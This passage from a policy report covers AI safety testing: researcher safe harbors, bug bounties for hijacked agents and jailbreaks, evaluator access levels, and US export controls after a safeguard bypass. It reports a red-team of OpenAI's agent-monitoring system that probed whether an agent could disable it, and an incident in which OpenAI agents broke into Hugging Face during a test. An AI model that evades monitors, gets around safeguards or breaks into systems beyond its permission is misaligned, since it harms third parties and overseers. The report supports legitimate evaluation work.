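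The 90.5% score is a rough estimate of the worst case, in which somebody restores the missing training, although few attackers could match Moonshot's resources. How much Moonshot has to remove to meet its aim depends on its rivals' models. The table shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open-weight model on this test without the cuts, but scored lower with them. If DeepSeek or another developer releases a stronger model, Moonshot could remove less next time and still keep to its aim.

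### Problems that remain open

AISI considers careful selection of training data and full-access audits to be two of the most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. It says that no current method can guarantee safety, and lists weaknesses in most of them:

| Method | Purpose | Weakness or open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Keep the model from learning harmful material | Filters make mistakes, and researchers don't fully understand how training data gives rise to harmful abilities |
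| Tamper-resistant training | Make safeguards survive later changes to the weights | Users can undo current methods quickly and cheaply |
| Tracing models | Identify which model a modified copy came from | Users can evade the techniques with some effort, and hosting platforms have to adopt them |
| Filters supplied with the model | Prevent accidents and misuse by unskilled users | Anyone who runs the model can switch them off |
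| Halting downloads | Slow the spread of a harmful model | Existing copies remain in use |

On filtering, AISI wants to know whether developers could teach a model false information about harmful topics, and what happens inside a model that lacks a piece of knowledge. In cybersecurity, false information meant to mislead attackers could also mislead defenders who rely on the model.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Open technical problems in open-weight AI model risk management*, set out 16 open challenges in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and the monitoring of models after release. They note that little research exists on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models. Better tracing of models would especially help investigators, who could then learn which ones attackers use and rely less on inferring this from the absence of public reports.

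AISI also recommends releasing a model in stages. A developer can start with vetted users, watch what they do and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable. Z.ai's two weeks with GLM-5.3 were a short version of this. For some systems, AISI lists the simpler option of not publishing the weights.

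## Who may test closed models and agents for flaws, and what protects them?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attack their own copy without asking the developer. Closed models run on somebody else's computers, usually under terms that forbid attacking them. Independent researchers test them through the public service. They choose their own questions, but they risk losing their accounts or facing a legal claim. Contracted evaluators have the developer's permission and usually see more, but the developer decides what they may look at and for how long.

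### What independent researchers risk

AI companies commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers must try to bypass them to test whether they work, and the company's automated systems can't easily distinguish this from an attack. In a policy brief, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) warns that good-faith researchers risk violating company policy and losing their accounts.

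A ban can end a project without any lawsuit, because the researcher can no longer repeat the tests or check whether the company has fixed the flaw. Around the start of 2024, Reid Southen, a concept artist for films, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen's account, and then the new accounts Southen opened to continue the work. Southen's research concerned copyright, and bans are probably a greater threat to people who study cyber misuse, because their prompts are what the companies' classifiers are built to detect.

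In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so people who are allowed to use a system probably don't commit a crime merely by breaking its terms of service. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban has a weaker defence, because the company has withdrawn its permission. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the act. Companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover someone who tests whether a model gives harmful advice, because harmful advice isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

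Researchers also face a risk under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software, and an account block might count as such a measure. The law has an exemption for good-faith security research, but researchers who test a program on somebody else's computer need the computer owner's authorisation. Closed models always run on somebody else's computer, so the exemption helps least when the developer hasn't agreed to the test.

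Researchers who find a flaw may not know where to report it. With ordinary software, it is usually clear who is responsible for fixing a vulnerability. But a trick that makes one company's agent obey instructions hidden in a web page may also work on its rivals' agents, just as attacks developed on open models have worked on closed ones. The researcher then has to contact each company separately and follow different rules each time, and firms that built products on those models may not hear about the flaw at all.

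### Promises not to sue or ban

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that the major AI developers offer researchers a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow set rules. The legal part of their proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, covers lawsuits, and the technical part covers account suspensions. Researchers need both, because losing an account can stop their work even if the developer has promised not to sue.

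A chart from that work, which Stanford HAI reproduces, compares the developers of seven systems, including GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini and Midjourney. It shows whether each developer protects research on AI safety flaws as well as conventional security, whether it explains suspensions and hears appeals, and whether it alone decides who deserves protection. The last point matters because researchers can't know beforehand whether they are protected if the company can decide afterwards that a test was not in good faith.

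One objection is that attackers will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answered that the promise would protect only people who follow rules such as reporting what they find and not harming users. They also suggested that companies let independent bodies, such as universities, help decide who gets protected access, or at least give suspended researchers a fair appeal. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the facts are known. It is weaker for account suspensions in cyber research, because a company that leaves a suspicious account open while it checks the user's story may give an attacker time to complete an attack.

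After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. But Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) soon made much the same request, recommending comprehensive safe harbors, fast-track appeals for researchers and subsidised API access. It also called for an access programme with an independent mediator, which would take some of the decisions away from the developers.

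In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, supported safe harbors for outside evaluators as a way to learn more than companies choose to disclose. SB 53, the AI law the state passed that September, protects some whistleblowers inside AI companies but does not give outside testers a safe harbor.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that organisations can adopt. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to waive any conflicting terms of service. It also agrees to support the researcher if somebody else brings a claim over authorised work. Many older safe harbors were written for people who break into software,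 and left it unclear whether they covered someone who only gets a model to misbehave.

Besides preventing a lawsuit by the company, this wording can put a researcher in a much better position under the anti-hacking and copyright laws, because both give weight to the owner's written authorisation. But it covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Agents often use other companies' websites and tools, and a developer can't give permission on those companies' behalf.

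Some researchers asked the US government for protection that wouldn't depend on each company's consent. The Copyright Office considers new exemptions to Section 1201 every three years, and the round that ended in October 2024 included a proposed exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The head of the office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, did not grant it. The office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201.

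The office was right that an exemption would not have prevented account bans, but it would have removed one legal threat. That matters to a student or freelancer who can't afford to go to court to find out what the law means. The current exemptions run until October 2027, so the refusal stands unless Congress changes the law or the next round grants the exemption.

### Reporting flaws that several models share

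*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report for researchers who find flaws. The report would identify the system and version, describe how to reproduce the problem, and estimate how often it occurs and how much harm it could do. Developers would accept these reports through disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security and include a safe harbor. A coordination centre would pass on reports of flaws that affect several developers' models.

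The frequency estimate is an important difference from ordinary bug reports. A software exploit often works every time on a given version, while a model may answer the same prompt safely nine times and dangerously the tenth. Without an estimate, the developer can't tell a one-off failure from a serious weakness, or check whether a fix has helped.

Coordinated disclosure is also harder to time when a flaw affects several companies' models. One company might fix it in a week and want the credit, while another needs three months to retrain its model. Publishing after the first fix would leave users of the slower company's model exposed, but waiting for the slowest company would keep users of all the others uninformed in the meantime. A coordinator could negotiate a common date but couldn't force a company to accept it.

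Developers have adopted parts of the existing system for handling software flaws. OpenAI (2025) can assign numbers in the CVE catalogue to flaws that outsiders report in its products. Its policy covers technical security vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or the software it distributes. A bug that exposes other users' conversations clearly qualifies, but a phrase that gets several companies' models to write malware is much harder to fit under the policy, since it isn't a fault in one product and may not expose anyone's data.

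### What companies pay for

Besides paying for flaws, a bug bounty gives researchers permission to test certain things. OpenAI now has separate programmes for conventional security, agent safety and biological risks:

| Programme | What it covers | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software, including ChatGPT, Codex and the API | $172,000, with bonuses |
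| Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account checks | $7,500 for agent flaws, as announced in March |
| Bio Bounty Program (private) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

The most relevant programme for research on agent misuse is the Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened to the public in March. It accepts reports of hijacked agents that leak private information or do something harmful. It also accepts reports of harmful actions by agents that no attacker has hijacked, if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. A security team might previously have rejected these reports because nobody had broken into anything.

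To qualify, a hijack must work at least 50% of the time. This makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some flaws that would be useful to attackers. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page that 10,000 agents read would take over 500 of them with a 5% success rate. OpenAI says it may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can take specific steps to fix them, which could include hijacks below the threshold.

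The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. This is understandable, since OpenAI would otherwise receive thousands of reports of rude answers. It does pay for some jailbreaks through private campaigns on particular harms. In July, for instance, OpenAI (2026) made its biology programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. But a jailbreak that makes an agent carry out a cyberattack is also a serious flaw, and a researcher who finds one has no standing public programme to send it to unless it fits another category or OpenAI makes an exception.

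The rewards are also uneven. When the safety programme opened, it paid up to $7,500 for flaws in agent products, while the security programme already paid up to $100,000, according to Quinn on the technology site Digit. In November OpenAI raised its security rewards again. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Critical flaws in core products now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and only exceptional ones reach $100,000.

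A hijacked agent with access to someone's email and files can do as much damage as many software flaws, so the gap in rewards is hard to justify by harm alone. OpenAI may expect hijacks to be far more common than critical software flaws, which would make high rewards expensive. It may reroute reports between the two programmes, which could help a researcher whose hijack also exposes a conventional vulnerability.

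OpenAI pays more for security reports that include a reliable proof of concept, because it helps engineers isolate the bug and see its impact. Independent researchers usually have to write the proof of concept without Daybreak Red, which OpenAI normally reserves for organisations.

Google started a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025, with a top reward of $30,000 including bonuses. It pays most for what it calls rogue actions, such as a hidden instruction that makes an assistant unlock someone's door. It also directs jailbreak reports elsewhere. Bounties at both companies therefore favour flaws that affect agents' actions over those that only affect a model's output.

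None of these programmes lets researchers test every system an agent interacts with. OpenAI's safety programme covers flaws in MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, but testers must follow the terms of service of any third party involved. A bounty rewards researchers for reporting a flaw to the company, but doesn't by itself give them the right to publish the report.

### How much contracted evaluators see

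Outsiders can't answer many questions about a closed model, however well protected they are. For example, they can't tell whether the developer's own tests gave worse results than it published. Contracted evaluators may be able to, depending on their terms, which have varied a lot. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels so that companies, evaluators and regulators could at least describe these terms in the same way. They matched each level to a standard in the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

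| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the EU code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model | Prompts and answers before release, written reasoning, a version without refusals, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with custom goals, direct tests of the classifiers |
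| Information | System prompt, topics in and left out of training, how well safeguards perform | Tool settings, detailed methods of the company's own tests | Full internal test reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

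Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They may be right technically, since developers have offered fine-tuning and output probabilities before. Lack of time was a more basic problem. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got far less.

They also admit that deeper access has drawbacks. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. With full access to activations and gradients, an evaluator might be able to reconstruct some of the model's parameters. Company staff have to supervise the work, which can delay a release. The model may also change so much during a long evaluation that the results no longer describe the released version.

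The suggested remedies, which come largely from other industries, include accounts that expire automatically, separation of duties, work on the company's premises and confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues conclude that these can probably keep the risks manageable. But a confidentiality clause that keeps attackers from learning a safeguard's weaknesses can also keep the public from learning that the company hasn't fixed them.

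*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. It points out that a model can cause harm without being released. Six months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. An evaluation of OpenAI's public products probably would not have prevented the break-in.

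Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident outsiders can be in an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice and recommend for all frontier developers, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information and assess risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, neither of which is feasible yet, auditors would rely on fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

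The two schemes don't correspond exactly. An evaluator could have AL3 access to a model and still provide little assurance about the company, for instance if nobody checked whether staff followed the rules for using the model. The highest assurance levels would require auditors to see some of a company's most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could view these on site under strict confidentiality, or that an AI system could analyse material too sensitive for auditors to see. The second idea would need an AI system that both the company and the auditors trust, which would be difficult because the audit is meant to determine whether AI systems are trustworthy.

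Brundage and colleagues also want targeted safe harbors for good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established best practices. They want to avoid a liability gap, in which nobody is responsible for the harm a careless test causes. Several of them work for organisations that could carry out audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues also propose stricter controls on auditors, including accreditation and a body that could withdraw it.

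### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The terms can differ greatly even when the same organisations are involved, as two pieces of work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise from 21 July to 11 August. Rein and Kaufman, one from METR and the other from Redwood Research, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misaligned behaviour. They aimed to estimate how much of the agents' activity it covered and whether an agent could disable or subvert it.

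Their access was unusually deep. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

The pair wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. METR published an account of the exercise on 22 October, ten weeks after it ended. This is close to coordinated disclosure, and with good reason, since a full public report could help someone evade the monitor. But outsiders have to trust METR's and OpenAI's judgement about what to leave out.

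The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was narrower. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The agreement excluded much of what a regulator would want to know, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes, the earlier incidents during training, and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

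OpenAI first planned to give the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' unedited reasoning but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the events under different conditions to find out what had caused them.

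OpenAI could redact the report that Wijk and colleagues published, but they state at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and their agreement did not cover confirming its claims. Readers can therefore rely on Wijk and colleagues' account of what the agents did, but it is not an endorsement of how OpenAI responded.

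### Who controls the evaluators?

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI did cover the cost of running the models that analysed the transcripts, which would have been roughly $400,000 at public prices. More importantly, the investigators needed OpenAI's permission to work there, and an evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may not be invited to the next investigation.

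Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between an audit team and a company it audits. They also call for new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. These safeguards would help reduce financial and career conflicts of interest, but they would do less about access, which a company can withhold unless a law or contract obliges it to cooperate.

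Companies have begun to make longer commitments. In October Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) noted that the arrangement raised questions about independence and transparency. Evaluators who work like employees can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a contract, but they may also come to share the company's point of view.

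In November OpenAI agreed to host staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for scope, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. Apollo's team of six has four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' training and controls.

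Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo, one of the evaluators, had also complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

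Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced one protection against this, OpenAI's agreement that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Such a right makes a vague or reassuring result harder to misuse, because readers can learn what the evaluators were unable to check, but it doesn't widen the evaluators' access. A company gives up very little by granting it if the access is as good as the company claims. Evaluators should probably insist on it in every contract.

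Evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

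The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing what the job seems to require. Without the investigation's findings or the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissal was fair. But even if OpenAI is entirely right, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say less. California's SB 53 may not reassure them, because it protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator such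 as METR. A written rule on what staff may discuss with evaluators, agreed before the work starts, would protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

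## When do governments decide who may use these models?

Companies usually decide who may use their closed models, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, three days after their release. No government can withdraw an open-weight model like this, so American officials and lawmakers have looked for ways to limit the use of Chinese ones.

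### The June export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong cyber safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

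On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

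Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

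Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily, and access returned in stages:

| Dates | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Selected Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | More than 100 approved US institutions, including their foreign employees | No customers |
| From 1 July | The approved US organisations, with others to follow | The public, worldwide |

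Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so defenders regained access to a slightly less useful Fable 5.

### Was the bypass serious enough?

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

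Anthropic also tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Officials may still have worried that a trick that worked for minor flaws would lead to one for serious flaws. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It also says that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This evidence makes a worldwide shutdown harder to justify, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic.

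Some observers suspected a political motive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep the models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic for advertising its model as a kind of weapon.

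The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that the dispute with Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its other customers had to wait, even though OpenAI was under no export order. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step.

Neither case followed a published standard for how bad a bypass must be before the government steps in. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first of these criteria. Officials would probably want someone other than the model's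 developer to do the scoring.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. The department can act within hours because it doesn't have to publish a general rule first. But other companies can't tell from the letter which of their own models might need a licence next.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

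The law firm doubts that either ground extends this far. A customer who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer, but the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no underlying technology was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

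Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for fears about foreign military intelligence. It objects that a rule tied to particular countries had become a licence requirement for every foreigner.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Because Lutnick withdrew the controls so soon, a court may never rule on whether they were lawful. Without a ruling, the government remains free to try again. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick had already reserved the right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed. It would be better for the department to publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer, as Mayer Brown suggests.

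### What nationality rules do to security research

Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to another country. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig warns that, besides checking who logs in, a company could need controls on internal tools and agents that pass requests to a restricted model. If a testing firm connects such a model to its shared bug tracker, a contractor in Poland could use the model without an Anthropic account.

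The firm could separate its staff by nationality, but its foreign experts might know the software best. A university group would face the same choice with its doctoral students, usually without a compliance department to help. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, told followers that the order would likely lead many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to go home.

The 26 June exemption solved this problem only for approved institutions. It let a Canadian employed by one of them use Mythos 5, but not one who maintained an open-source library in their spare time and had no employer on the list. These maintainers often look after code that American companies depend on. If they can't use a model to check a reported flaw or test a patch, American users wait longer for the fix.

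Nationality is a useful test because a passport is easier to check than a person's intentions, and because foreign intelligence services can put pressure on their countries' citizens. But the June order treated a British government tester and a Russian intelligence officer alike, and did not restrict American criminals. A rule based on an organisation's links to particular governments would fit the stated danger better, though it would require more investigation.

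A future nationality rule might not force a complete shutdown. Anthropic now collects government photo ID from individuals who apply for its vetted tiers, so it could exclude some of them by nationality without cutting off the rest. Screening everyone who uses a public model this way would be much harder.

### Allied governments and their testers

Allies had begun to rely on these models before June. Anthropic had recently added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, as CyberScoop reported. Those partners could not use the successor to Mythos Preview, but they presumably kept Mythos Preview itself, because the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models.

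Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. It also reports American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company. The US government may therefore distrust an organisation even if it is based in an allied country.

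The order also affected the people who test the models for governments. The UK's AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but its non-American staff, including Britons, would have needed a licence to continue. The institutions approved on 26 June were American, so AISI probably had to wait until the end of the month. AISI might have helped to settle how serious the bypass was, but it could not examine the model while officials were arguing about it.

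AISI has since had deep access to other American models, including versions of GPT-6 Astra with their cyber safeguards off. It works with developers by agreement, but the European Commission has a stronger legal position because the EU's AI Act lets it request access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. If the United States refused a licence for that access, the developer could not obey both governments.

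American officials work more closely with the developers. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new models and called for a formal process to assess their cyber capabilities. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to models and safeguards, dedicated staff and computing power, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It wants this kind of oversight written into law and applied equally to all leading developers.

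The US government also kept a say in who may use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials on access for more Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. Anthropic now also works with the government to review applications for Specialized Access, its tier for testing critical infrastructure.

Officials may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign service when Anthropic's own checks find nothing wrong, which is a good reason to involve them. But an applicant can't easily dispute secret intelligence, or tell whether the company or the government objected. A foreign grid operator would also have to accept that American officials might see its request to test its own power network.

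### Sanctions threats and bans on Chinese models

An order like the June one works because Anthropic can switch off its servers. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only if they target the right chokepoints. American proposals have focused on the Chinese companies that release the models and the American organisations that use them.

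On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers, citing theft of intellectual property, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported. Bessent said separately that he supported open-source AI. Three days later, Caixin's *美财政部威胁制裁中国模型 硅谷200家企业联名反对* (2026) noted that the government had not published specific evidence and that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies had jointly opposed a ban on Chinese open models. Sanctions might deter American websites from hosting new releases, but would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

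In October, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A Senate bill, the *Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025*, would extend a DeepSeek ban to contractors' work for the government. In September 2026, Congress took up a gentler bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

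The broadest proposal came on 20 November from two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. Their joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), follows a seven-month investigation that included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, testing Chinese models systematically, and requiring an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The bans would need a law or an agency rule to take effect.

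### The security case

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. Garbarino and Moolenaar think a model could be harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They also warn that a Chinese model may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

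They also worry about attackers. They note that GLM-5.3 builds exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, and that anyone can strip its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They conclude that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, which partly supports this conclusion.

The chairs also cite a real attack. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days, reportedly using a Chinese open-source penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case is serious, and it is useful evidence because few attacks with such models are publicly documented. It doesn't show that the banks would have been safe without DeepSeek, because the attacker might have used another model.

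### What defenders would lose

The proposed bans would not stop an attack like the South Korean one, because attackers aren't bound by American federal contracts and would keep using the model after American defenders had given it up. The bans address the chairs' other concern much better, because they would keep a model with possible hidden flaws out of government work and power stations.

A broad ban could take away a tool defenders sometimes need. Hugging Face investigated its break-in with a Chinese model after closed models had blocked its requests. Under such a ban, a security firm working on a federal contract might have to choose between a closed model that refuses to read the evidence and an American open-weight model that does the job less well. The chairs themselves found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.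 They recommend building one, and it would make sense to do that before the ban takes effect.

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will, as always, ignore security and safety to save money upfront. If he is right, there is a good case for rules on what goes into a product. There is a weaker case for restricting investigators who choose a model because no other will answer them.

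How a company runs the model also matters. Airbnb said it used mostly American models and ran a limited number of Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. This keeps customers' data away from the Chinese developer but doesn't remove any bad behaviour the model learned in training. Running a model on an isolated computer to read logs is even safer, because the model can't send data out or change a live system. It could still miss something important, so investigators would need to check its conclusions.

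In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. For security work, a sensible compromise would be to restrict their use in live government and infrastructure systems but allow isolated research and incident response. An earlier bill to keep foreign adversaries' AI out of federal agencies (covered by SecurityWeek) also made an exception for research. The chairs' plan would need a similar exception, because nobody can test Chinese models systematically without permission to run them.

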